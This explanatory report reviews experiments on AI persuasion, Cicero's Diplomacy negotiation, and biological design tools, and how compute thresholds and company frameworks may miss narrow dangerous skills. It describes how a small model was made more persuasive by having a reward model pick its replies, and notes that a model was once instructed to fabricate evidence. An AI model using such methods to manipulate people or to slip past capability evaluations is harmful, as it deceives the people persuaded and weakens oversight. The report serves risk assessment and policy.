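| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour; prizes up to £1,000; about £8.50 per conversation | 21 days' notice; 8 hours' paid research; 1.5 hours' practice | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | £30 an hour; prizes up to £1,000; about £10 per conversation | About 6 weeks' notice; 16 hours' paid research; 7 hours' practice | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

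The AI's effect was about 12.9 points, calculated by adding its lead over the elite debaters to their effect. The debaters' effect was roughly two-thirds as large as the AI's, and the random laypeople's was a little over a third as large. The debaters and selected laypeople had a financial reason to try to match the AI, because their payment for each conversation depended on how they did relative to it.

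The researchers built the coached debaters a tool based on the AI that had beaten them. The debaters could talk to the AI, read its instructions and see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the persuadee. They could also pick any point in an old transcript and see what the AI would have written there. After two four-hour sessions with the tool, they argued the same issues again.

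The fall from 4.6 to 4.1 in the table is a poor measure of what coaching achieved, because the 4.6 compares the debaters with the AI's average across three experiments. Before coaching, the debaters were 6.0 points behind the AI in their own experiment. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point after coaching, which could easily be chance (the interval runs from −0.5 to 2.5). The rest of the narrowing from 6.0 to 4.1 is probably due to a slightly weaker AI result in the second experiment.

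A group average could hide one exceptional persuader, so the researchers estimated an effect for each person in the first two experiments. The AI's average was 13.9 points, and the best human, a coached debater, reached 9.9. Because each person had at most a few dozen conversations, which left a lot of room for luck, the researchers adjusted these estimates towards the group average. This could make an outstanding person look ordinary. Without the adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's average, but about 16 would have been by chance if everyone had been exactly as good as the AI. There is therefore little sign that anyone was more persuasive than the AI.

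The AI's average effect was therefore superhuman in these experiments, which were typed conversations about public policy between strangers, with paid participants. AISI's summary, *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), likewise limits the finding to short text conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues note that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they recruited, and so might someone the listener already knows and trusts.

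The humans also started out knowing less about what persuades people. The AI's instructions came from research on this kind of conversation, whereas the human persuaders got no feedback on how persuasive they were until the coaching stage. This may have made them less persuasive in the first experiment, but coaching helped only a little, which suggests that the difference in knowledge doesn't explain most of the gap.

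### Writing at human length and speed

In the first experiment, elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write an average reply of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues call this rate of writing throughput. In the second experiment, they added a constrained AI, which had no lead over the debaters because it had to write messages about as long as theirs and wait about as long before sending them.

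Controlling the delay was easy, but the models did not keep reliably to a word limit. The researchers therefore reset the requested length each day so that the overall average would come out right:

requested length = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average message length, p is the share of the sample already collected, and M is the model's average length so far. Suppose E is 51 words and the model has averaged 60 over the first half of the sample. The formula then gives a requested length of (51 − 30) / 0.5 = 42 words for the second half, which brings the overall average back to 51.

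The constrained AI tied with the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6), though either side could have had an advantage too small for the experiment to detect. The unconstrained AI beat the constrained one by 4.2 points (2.8 to 5.5), about the same as the unconstrained AI's lead over the coached debaters.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the unconstrained AI wins because it can fit more information into a conversation. They used an automated system to count the fact-checkable claims in each conversation. The unconstrained AI made about 37 and the constrained AI about 12. Across the groups of humans and AI models, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variance in persuasive effect. The relationship is logarithmic, so going from 3 claims to 6 should add about as much persuasion as going from 20 to 40.

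Persuadees' own ratings support the same conclusion. The constraint lowered their ratings of the AI's arguments, and of how much they had learned, by about 12 points each. Ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by only 6 or 7 points, and the AI seemed more human under the constraint. The AI's lead was also larger among people who knew less about an issue (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4), as we would expect if the AI persuades mainly by giving people new information.

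The evidence that throughput affects persuasion is stronger than the evidence that the number of claims does. Random assignment to the constrained or unconstrained AI shows that length and speed together make a difference, but nobody randomly varied the number of claims while holding length and speed constant. Longer messages might instead persuade because they look knowledgeable, and people might lose interest when they wait a minute and a half for a reply. The 89% figure compares averages for a small number of groups, only four of them human. Liu and colleagues suggest another explanation for their quiz result, that language models express more conviction than people do.

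The claim counts are also puzzling. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies an increase from roughly 3 to 4.6. The constrained AI made about 12 claims in messages of similar length but was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Cutting the AI's claims from 37 to 12 made it about 4 points less persuasive, yet the gap between its 12 claims and the coached debaters' 4.6, which is nearly as large proportionally, made no difference.

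So the debaters seem to have been more persuasive per claim. The researchers' regression, which compared humans and AI at the same number of claims, gives some support for this. With the constrained AI included, humans were 1.4 points ahead, although the interval (−0.1 to 3.0) just includes zero. With it excluded, humans were 0.9 points behind, which could also be chance.

### Better arguments or only faster ones

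These results suggest that current models persuade more because they say more, and there is no good evidence that they argue better than the best people. At human length and speed, the models were about as persuasive as some of the world's best debaters after coaching. That is far above Project Debater's level, but it isn't superhuman.

The distinction matters little in practice for typed conversation, since nobody who uses an AI to persuade people has to slow it down. It is mainly useful for predicting where the AI's lead will hold. Listeners can take in only so many words a minute, whoever is speaking, so if throughput is the main cause of the lead, the lead should be much smaller in spoken conversation. Speech also differs from text in other ways, such as tone of voice and rapport, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether people would do better or worse when speaking.

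The chat rules also limited how much the human persuaders could write. The website disabled copying and pasting for everyone to keep AI-generated text out of the human messages, and human persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. A campaign worker with a file of prepared answers could send 300 words in a few seconds, but nobody has tested how well an expert would do with such a file. The experiments also did not test the "coach" that Kokotajlo described, an AI that advises a human during the conversation. The debaters used the AI only to practice beforehand.

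More information is not always more accurate. In the contest with experts, some models were more accurate on average than the human groups, and others were far less accurate. In earlier experiments, AISI found that changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, possibly because a model that makes more and more claims eventually runs out of reliable ones. AISI notes that this finding does not mean false claims persuade better than true ones.

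### Raising money for charity

The fourth experiment measured donations, because people can say they agree with something and do nothing about it. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm whose canvassing team had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked to a canvasser or to Claude Opus 4.6, typically for ten minutes, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The AI's instructions were to use concrete facts to explain what a donation would achieve.

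In the November version of the paper, the AI's lead over the canvassers is 14.7 percentage points of the bonus, or about 15p per person. In the June version, the lead was 10.8 points. The AI raised donations by 17.2 points relative to a control conversation, and the canvassers raised them by 6.4. The "nearly 3x" in the original abstract is the ratio of these two increases.

The people being persuaded gave only a fraction of a pound, out of a bonus they had just received, whereas the firm's own figures work out at about £36.50 per donor, and those donors were giving their own money. Linch (2026) similarly objects in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that such small donations may tell us little about real giving. The canvassers also had to type, although they normally work by talking to people.

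The donation result shows that the AI's lead extends beyond survey answers. It is less clear whether throughput explains the lead in donations. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which information-dense conversations were less effective at getting people to take political action, and did not test a constrained AI in the fundraising experiment. The people being persuaded rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven persuasion techniques the researchers asked about, including six that its instructions had not mentioned. The AI may have been good at many techniques, or people who enjoyed the conversation may have given it high marks for everything.

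When the researchers surveyed the participants again in September 2026, the effects on attitudes had shrunk substantially for both AI and human persuaders. This follow-up typically came 10 months after the conversations with laypeople and debaters and about 5 months after those with canvassers. When participants in the fundraising experiment received a new £1 bonus, the earlier conversation no longer had a detectable effect on how much they gave. The AI's superiority is therefore clearest immediately after a single conversation, and these experiments cannot show what repeated conversations would do.

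### How isolated the skill is

These experiments do not establish that persuasion is an isolated skill. Most of the winning models were among the strongest general models of their time, and their broad knowledge, good writing and ability to follow an argument should all help in a policy discussion. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the newest models, was consistently the most persuasive, which fits with persuasion improving alongside other skills.

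The history also fits that idea, but only loosely. AI systems first lost to experts, then roughly matched mostly ordinary people, then beat experts, while their general ability was rising quickly. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) attributes the newest results to both stronger models and live conversation, but finds no sign of comparable persuasion outside experiments. Because the models and the format changed together, the history cannot show how much each contributed.

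AI skill at persuasion looks extraordinary relative to the variation among people. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the standard deviation of skill among persuaders within the same group is only about 0.7 points. Dividing the AI's 8.2-point lead over random laypeople by 0.7 gives a z-score of about 12, whereas full marks on the AIME mathematics contest give only 2.5. The z-score for persuasion is so high partly because 0.7 is probably too small for the general population, since the selected laypeople did 2.5 points better than the random ones. But even a standard deviation of 2 points would give a z-score of about 4.

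However, a skill can have a high z-score without being isolated. Any language model would have an even more extreme z-score for typing speed, but that isn't an unexpected peak, because all language models type fast. If most of the AI's lead in persuasion comes from throughput, much of that lead reflects an advantage that language models in general have over people. To tell whether persuasion is isolated in a particular model, evaluators need to compare that model with others of similar general ability.

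Some evidence suggests that persuasion can improve separately from general ability. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models and concluded that the persuasive power of current and near-future AI is likely to come more from post-training and prompting than from personalization or model scale. If so, two models with the same general ability could differ considerably in how well they persuade.

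Altman predicted that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it became superhuman at general intelligence. So far, this has held up in a narrow sense. By May 2026, general models had out-persuaded experts in typed conversations, but GPT-6 Astra, released four months later, still matched a professional on only about a fifth of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. The forecast holds up less well if persuasion includes building relationships, negotiating, holding public attention and starting movements. Linch puts current AI somewhere between the median person and the median professional on that broader definition.

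Throughput is also a reason to consider weaker models. Small, cheap language models can write 300 words in seconds too. If much of the advantage comes from the volume of information, a model might gain that advantage without high general ability, provided it can produce enough relevant claims that listeners find believable.

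## Weak or small models built for one dangerous skill

A small language model can be about as persuasive as one trained with roughly 50 times as much computing power, if a second model chooses its replies. Hackenburg and colleagues found this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, the 2025 study that preceded the contest with experts. Its three experiments tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 UK adults. The procedure was much like the later contest's, but the conversations were shorter, averaging nine minutes, and all the persuaders were AI models.

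### A small persuader and its reward model

The small model was Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta released for anyone to download. It has 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and models of this size can run on a laptop. The researchers first gave it ordinary chat training on 100,000 general conversations, from which they had removed examples of an AI declining a request. They then set out to make it more persuasive, a process they call persuasion post-training. The supplement to the journal version by Hackenburg and colleagues gives the steps of the method that worked best:

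1. The researchers collected 56,283 conversations from the first experiment and recorded how persuaded each participant was at the end.
2. They cut each conversation after every turn, so a conversation of seven turns became seven training examples.
3. They trained a reward model to read a partial conversation and predict how persuaded the participant would eventually be. The reward model also had to predict the participant's next message and ratings of the conversation, which helped stop it from fitting quirks of the examples.
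4. In the second experiment, Llama-3.1-8B wrote 12 candidate replies at each turn. The reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

With this method, participants saw only the Llama-3.1-8B replies that the reward model rated most persuasive. The small model itself was unchanged, so its knowledge and reasoning were no better than before.

The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good examples. They discarded conversations from the least persuasive models. From the rest, they kept the quarter in which participants' final agreement most exceeded what their initial views and backgrounds predicted. The table shows each method's persuasive effect, in points, for the small model and a much larger one from the same family.

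| | No persuasion training | Fine-tuned on good dialogues | Replies chosen by reward model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.9 | 6.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 7.6 | 7.8 | 9.8 | 9.9 |

The August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, without persuasion training, scored about 8.6. The small model with the reward model scored the same as GPT-4o or slightly higher, and the difference could easily be chance. Across the two Llama models, the reward model added 2.3 points on average. Fine-tuning added 0.3, which was not statistically significant.

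Fine-tuning may have failed because a single conversation is weak evidence of the persuader's skill. People change their answers for many reasons, so the most successful quarter of conversations probably included many in which the persuader was just lucky. The reward model had more information because it learned from failures as well as successes.

Choosing among candidates helps only if they differ. Suppose the persuasiveness of the candidates follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, and the reward model's scores have a correlation of ρ with their true persuasiveness. The best-scoring of 12 replies then beats the average reply by about:

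gain = 1.63 × ρ × s

With 20 candidates, the multiplier rises only to 1.87, so generating more replies soon adds little. The formula also fits a result for commercial models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which gained only 0.6 points on average from the reward model. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, which would make s smaller. They also think a reward model could do better than theirs, because theirs only chose among replies written under the same persuasion strategy.

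### Training compared with scale

Larger models were only slightly more persuasive. Across all the models, a tenfold increase in training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) was associated with a gain of 1.59 points. Among models that the researchers had given identical chat training, which is the fairer comparison, the gain was 1.83 points. At the latter rate, it would take about 46 times as much compute to match the 3.0 points that Llama-3.1-8B gained from the reward model. The larger Llama model took about 50 times as much compute to train as the small one, but without persuasion training it was only 1.7 points more persuasive.

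Developers' own post-training made a large difference too. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the researchers believed the two were the same size. Tailoring arguments to individuals by giving models information such as their age, party and initial opinion added only about 0.4 points.

The small model's score of 9.0 looks less impressive beside these results. GPT-3.5, an older and much weaker OpenAI model, scored 8.4 without persuasion training, so matching the August 2024 GPT-4o did not take exceptional skill. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o scored 11.8, well above the small model. Persuasiveness varies less between models than many other abilities do, so a weak model needs less improvement to match a strong one.

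### How small the system really was

The main weakness of the result is that the small model relied on a large one to judge its replies. This reward model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had fine-tuned through OpenAI's paid service. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg says that very small models "can be fine-tuned to be as persuasive as massive, proprietary AI systems". The experiment does not fully support this claim, because fine-tuning the small model itself brought no clear benefit.

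Someone who wanted every part of the system to be small could train a small reward model on the same conversations, or train the small persuader on the replies that the large reward model preferred and then run it without the reward model. Both techniques are standard, but the study tested neither. Judging persuasiveness may take more general ability than writing persuasively does, in which case a small reward model would choose badly.

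The data would not be a serious obstacle. The 56,283 conversations come to about 8,400 hours at nine minutes each. At the $20 an hour that Barnes assumed, the participants' time would cost about $170,000, less than 0.2% of Barnes's $100 million budget.

The study also can't show that the small model was superhuman, because it included no human persuaders. The model's 9.0 points are close to the 8.3 that elite debaters scored in the 2026 contest, but the two numbers are not comparable. The contest used ten policies that the debaters had helped to choose, while the small model argued about hundreds of issues and followed a randomly assigned strategy.

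When the reward model chose their replies, the Llama models made about one more fact-checkable claim per conversation, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points. This fits the finding that AI persuades largely by supplying information. A small model might be able to make up for its limited knowledge by inventing facts. The researchers told the larger Llama model to fabricate evidence whenever that would help, but it was no more persuasive than when they told it to use real information. However, the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of how much lying can increase persuasion.

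### Negotiation and hidden intentions

Negotiating with rivals who have plans of their own is harder than persuading someone in a single conversation. The best-known system specialised for such negotiation is Meta's Cicero, from 2022. It plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. Before each turn the players negotiate privately in pairs, and then everyone moves at once. Promises are not binding, so players must work out whom to trust.

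*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes how Cicero divides the work. A planning program predicts what each player will do and chooses Cicero's moves. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters then writes messages that fit those moves. For example, if the plan needs Italy's help to take Bulgaria, the language model writes a message asking Italy for support. Other programs discard messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or reveal too much.

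The planning program assumes that each player wants to win but also tends to play as people usually do. It gives every possible policy (a set of probabilities for the player's moves) a value:

value = expected game result − λ × distance from typical human play

The program estimates how people typically play by imitating recorded games and considering the conversation so far. The larger λ is, the more it expects a player to do what people normally do in that position rather than make the strongest move. Cicero uses a smaller λ to choose its own moves than to predict other people's, which lets it avoid conventional moves that are mistakes.

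Cicero needed the human games because practice against itself was not enough. A chess program can become unbeatable by playing copies of itself, but in a game that requires cooperation, the copies may settle on habits that human allies don't share. Earlier negotiating programs trained this way drifted into language nobody could interpret. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore used 125,261 games from a Diplomacy website. About a third of them included dialogue, which came to 12.9 million messages.

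In 40 anonymous online games, Cicero's average score was 25.8%, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%. An equal split between seven players would give each about 14%. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. Bakhtin and colleagues call this strong human-level performance, which is short of superhuman.

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested whether Cicero owed its success to negotiating. They ran 24 games with two to four people each and copies of Cicero in the other seats. Before each round of negotiation, people entered the moves they were planning. The researchers counted an attempt at persuasion as successful if a person dropped a planned move for one that another player had suggested. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people, while Cicero succeeded in only 10.9% of its attempts.

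Cicero nevertheless won 20 of the 24 games, and Wongkamjan and colleagues take this as strong evidence of superhuman strategy. The win count exaggerates its advantage, because copies of Cicero filled 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally good. Results for individual countries are better evidence. Cicero ended with more territory than people did when playing each of the seven countries, though the margin was wide for Austria (7.9 supply centres against 1.0) and negligible for Italy (4.1 against 3.9).

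The researchers also had copies of Cicero play each other, some of which could send messages. The most useful form of communication added about 0.2 supply centres, and may have added nothing, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. Most of Cicero's advantage came from the planning program, but someone who looked only at its results against people might have concluded that its small language model was an exceptional negotiator.

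Distrust of machines may explain part of Cicero's poor record at persuasion. The players knew that some opponents were bots and became good at spotting them. They marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies and 7.1% of people's, although Cicero broke its commitments less often than people did. The software used to detect persuasion also missed about a quarter of cases.

Later work on negotiation has not produced a specialised system that is clearly superhuman. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) mentions two successors to Cicero, Richelieu and DipLLM, which aimed to improve play through self-play and light fine-tuning. The paper itself contributes software that lets any general language model play the full game without special training. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) studied negotiating style. In human games, all eight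 tactics they measured were associated with gains in territory, most strongly discussing specific moves. Language models used a different mix of tactics from people, and fine-tuning brought them closer to the human style, which does not make them better negotiators than people.

The clearest sign of superhuman ability is still in the choice of moves. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports what Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, thought of Diplodocus, Meta's system for the version of Diplomacy without messages. Diplodocus used strategies that experienced players usually avoid, such as playing Germany as a naval power, and Zijlstra adopted some of its strategies. One expert's account doesn't establish how well Diplodocus plays, but people rarely learn new strategies from a program that plays worse than they do.

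Training has also improved models at Werewolf, a game in which some players hide their roles and the rest try to identify them. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) compares a model before and after reinforcement learning on the game. Raters who didn't know which version they were judging scored its ability to read other players at 1.35 out of 5 before training and 2.25 after. The second score is still low and is compared only with the first, so it gives no reason to call the trained model superhuman.

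### Biological design models

Among systems that could contribute to serious harm, biological design models are the most like chess programs. They belong to a wider group of AI-enabled biological tools. *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, by Smith, Rose and colleagues, describes these tools as narrow but highly capable AI trained on biological data. Biological design models find patterns in large sets of biological measurements and use them to predict how a molecule will behave or to propose a new one. Scientists use these models to develop medicines and vaccines.

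No person can do this work by inspecting the data, so there is no natural human baseline. Without the tools, scientists would rely on experiments and slower calculations. In *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a presentation for the research institute RAND Europe, Zakaria (2026) says that the tools compress years of experimental work. They are superhuman in the way a calculator is, and the more useful measure is the uplift they give a scientist.

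A model trained only on biological data hasn't learned to do anything else. It can't hold a conversation, plan a project or notice that its user has misunderstood a result. Its output is also only a prediction, which somebody with the right skills and equipment has to test.

In 2025, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published an index of the risks from AI biological tools. They found 1,131 tools in eight categories and assessed 57 of the most advanced. They considered what each tool could contribute to misuse, how mature it was and how easily people could get it. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 of the 57 received a "Red" rating, meaning high concern, and 15 an "Amber" rating, meaning they needed case-by-case follow-up. The other 29 needed no immediate action.

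The index sorts tools for closer examination, and a Red rating doesn't mean anyone has used the tool to cause harm or shown that a novice could. The 57 tools were among the most advanced, so the share of Red ratings is weak evidence about biological tools in general.

According to Zakaria, more than 60% of the Red tools were open source, which makes them hard to protect because nobody can recall a tool once people have downloaded it. A chatbot's developer can train it to refuse dangerous requests and can monitor its users, but a design model takes biological data as input, so it has no plain-language request to refuse. Many of the tools also need little computing power, so controls on powerful hardware may not reach their developers.

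Developers can instead restrict who can use tools that are not yet public. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposes "managed access" in *Safeguarding against global catastrophe*. Developers would match the level of access to a tool's risk and check that users have a legitimate purpose.

RAND is now developing the Risk Index Observatory as a successor to the index. The 2025 assessment describes the tools at one point in time, and most of the 57 had appeared within the previous 18 months. The observatory would search for new tools automatically, screen them with a language model and pass the most worrying to experts. RAND also plans a calculator that developers can use to estimate the risk of their own tools.

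The tools' narrowness may matter less when general AI systems can use them. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, says that biological tools differ in risk. It concentrates on those that contribute materially to biological design or planning, especially when AI agents use them. Zakaria likewise expects the risk to change fundamentally when a general model supplies the planning and reasoning that a design model lacks. The combination would then be dangerous even if neither part looked alarming when tested alone.

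### What each system needed

| System | Data | Computing power | Feedback | Level compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B with reward model | 56,283 conversations with paid participants | A small free model and a fine-tuned GPT-4o | Survey answers after about nine minutes | Not tested against people |
| Cicero | 125,261 online games, some with dialogue | A small language model, plus planning and self-play | Game results, and human games to imitate | Human-level overall; stronger at planning, weaker at persuasion |
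| Biological design models | Large collections of biological measurements | Often modest | Recorded experiments; new ones need a laboratory | No direct human equivalent |

Each of these systems relied on models or data that had taken other people a lot of work to produce. Llama-3.1-8B learned from 15.6 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) before anyone trained it to persuade, and the reward model began with all of GPT-4o's abilities. Cicero used years of play by human hobbyists, and biological models learn from measurements that many laboratories have gathered. Building a narrow skill can therefore take few resources, even if starting from nothing would take many. This also limits how isolated a language skill can be, since a model needs a fair amount of general knowledge and fluency before training it to persuade is any use.

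The type of feedback probably matters more than the model's size. Barnes pointed out that feedback on persuasion comes quickly. Cicero's planning program could practise against itself because the rules of Diplomacy determine who wins, but there is no such rule for whether a message will earn a person's trust. Biological models can learn from old experiments, though their predictions become less reliable as designs move further from what scientists have measured.

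By this standard, breaking into computer systems should be easier to train in isolation than political strategy, because a computer can automatically check whether an attack on a test system worked. But learning to find new weaknesses in software may also take broad reasoning ability that a small model lacks, and none of these three cases tests that.

Feedback also determines which skill a developer gets. The reward model learned to predict people's survey answers at the end of a short conversation, so a model trained with it gets better at changing those answers. It might be no better at keeping someone's trust for a month, or at getting them to act against their own interests. Training for those skills would require following people for much longer, and each result would cost far more.

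## Which models and which skills the tests leave out

Before anyone runs a thorough test for a dangerous skill, somebody has to choose the model, list the skill as a threat, and decide that the results of cheaper tests justify paying for the thorough one. An isolated skill can be missed at any of these steps, even if the thorough test would have found it.

### Small and narrow models under the law

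Laws on advanced AI select models mainly by training compute. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to evaluate "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" and reduce the risks. A model belongs to this group if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the European Commission designates it. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training takes more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic calculations such as multiplying two numbers. A developer can contest this by showing that the model poses no systemic risk. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which became law in September 2025, has a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations.

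A simple rule gives a good estimate of a language model's training compute:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Llama-3.1-8B, the small model in the persuasion experiments, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 7.5 × 10²³ operations, roughly 1/13 of the EU threshold and 1/130 of California's. For Llama-3.1-405B, the larger model from the same family, the same calculation gives 3.8 × 10²⁵, almost four times the EU threshold.

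The small model had a persuasive effect of 9.0 points when a reward model chose its replies, compared with 7.6 points for the large model without persuasion training. The EU threshold would therefore have selected the less persuasive model.

Persuasion training adds very little to the count of training operations. By the same rule, training a reward model the size of Llama-3.1-8B on the study's 56,283 conversations would take about 3.8 × 10¹⁹ operations, if each conversation became seven examples of 2,000 tokens. That is about 1/20,000 of the operations used in the original training. Writing 12 candidate replies and picking the best adds nothing to the count, because it happens after training. The study's actual reward model was a fine-tuned GPT-4o, which is larger than the model in this estimate.

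A specialised model can also fall outside the rules because it isn't general. Article 51 of the EU AI Act concerns models that have "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A biological design model that only proposes molecules doesn't fit this description, however much compute its developer uses.

The European Commission's power to designate individual models could fill part of the gap. *Recital 111* allows it to designate a general-purpose model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold, so a small language model with a large effect on public opinion might qualify. But the Commission would first have to learn that the model had this skill. The recital also asks for thresholds and benchmarks that are "strong predictors of generality", which would not help anyone find a model with an isolated skill.

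Other parts of the Act, including a ban on certain manipulative practices, apply to AI systems of any size. The chapter on prohibited practices has applied since February 2025 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025). However, banning a harmful use doesn't require anyone to find out which models would be good at it.

Compute thresholds are practical because developers know approximately how much compute a model will use before training starts, and models trained with more compute are generally more capable. Lowering the EU threshold far enough to include Llama-3.1-8B would also bring in many ordinary small models. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed the existing threshold within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it. The Commission had not committed to doing so. If it raised the threshold to keep up with the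 largest models, small ones would be even further below it.

Choosing models by their measured ability would catch some that compute thresholds miss, but probably not those with the narrowest skills. Epoch AI notes that its general index can give low ratings to models specialised for a narrow domain. In a plain average of 39 benchmarks, for example, a model that improves by two standard deviations on one benchmark and stays the same on the others gains only 0.05 standard deviations overall. If none of the 39 tests persuasion, a model could become much more persuasive without changing its average.

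### How companies and institutes choose models

Companies can test more models than the law requires. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the company's main policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, does not depend on legal compute thresholds. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies whenever a release or update could plausibly take a model past a capability threshold and OpenAI has not already dealt with the risks involved. This covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, as well as "incremental updates or distilled models with unexpectedly significant increases in capability". A distilled model is a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one.

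This rule suits isolated skills better than a compute threshold does, because it can apply to small models. But someone has to notice the unexpected increase first, and they might need the tests that the rule is supposed to trigger to do so. When OpenAI fine-tunes or distils a model from one below its thresholds, it also ordinarily requires no additional safety measures unless it has reason to believe that capability has increased significantly.

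An update can greatly change a model's skill without changing the model's size, as the 3.5-point gain in persuasiveness between two versions of GPT-4o suggests. An evaluator who used only size to decide when to retest would have had no reason to test the newer version.

A company can also decide that a new model isn't a frontier model. OpenAI gave this reason for releasing GPT-4.1 without a safety report in April 2025, according to Goldman and Kahn's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). They also quote Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who objected that the updated framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. In 2023, OpenAI had promised to test versions it had fine-tuned for each kind of misuse. The 2025 framework calls for tests suited to the access users will have, with fine-tuning as an example for models that OpenAI releases for download.

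Government testers have limited time and also tend to choose the strongest models. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) covers two open-weight models, which anyone can download. The institute chose them because each was a candidate for the most cyber-capable open model when it was released. Choosing models this way makes sense for measuring how far open models lag behind closed ones, but it would not find a weak model with one strong skill.

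### Persuasion as a tracked risk

Even a model that goes through every test may have a skill that none of them measures. Persuasion has been on and off OpenAI's list. OpenAI (2023) included it in the first Preparedness Framework, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The company defined four levels of risk from persuasion:

| Level | How persuasive the model's content is |
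|---|---|
| Low | Comparable to a low-quality article |
| Medium | Comparable to typical human writing, or to a conversation with a typical person |
| High | Comparable to a "country-wide change agent" |
| Critical | Able to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest |

OpenAI would release a model only if every risk was rated medium or lower after safeguards. Because abilities in different domains might improve at different rates, an increase in any one category was enough to trigger OpenAI's procedures.

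The result of the 2026 contest with experts falls in the large gap between a typical person and someone who changes a whole country. The models beat elite debaters, which is well above the medium level, but nobody measured their influence on a nation. OpenAI would have had to decide whether the result counted as high, and that decision would have determined whether it could release the models.

In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. The new framework tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To qualify, a capability must create a risk that meets five criteria:

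- plausible: there is an identifiable way for the capability to cause severe harm
- measurable: evaluators can find or build tests that closely track the potential for that harm
- severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars
- net new: people could not already cause the same harm with the tools available in about 2021
- instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm immediately, or nobody can feasibly prevent it once the event has happened

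OpenAI explained that persuasion did not fit the criteria and that many of its risks needed society-level solutions. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would instead set rules for its models' behaviour, restrict their use in political campaigning and lobbying, and investigate misuse such as influence operations.

The company did not say which criteria persuasion failed, but the last one is probably the hardest to meet. A manipulated election could cause enormous harm, but usually through decisions people make afterwards, which leaves time to respond. The 2026 experiments also found that attitude changes shrank substantially within months.

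Mowshowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society but thought OpenAI should still deal with the risk itself. Oren Etzioni, a former chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, told Goldman and Kahn that the change was a mistake because language models are becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, said the change ignored context, because persuasion may be much more dangerous to children or to people living under authoritarian governments.

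An AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Goldman and Kahn defended the decision. The researcher thought OpenAI could reasonably handle malicious persuasion through its terms of service, because the risk is difficult to test before release and less clearly defined than a cyber or biological attack. Later experiments have weakened the first reason, since researchers can now measure the persuasive effect of a short conversation to within about two points. But they still can't tell from this how much harm a model could do to an election, and OpenAI's measurability criterion requires tests that track the harm.

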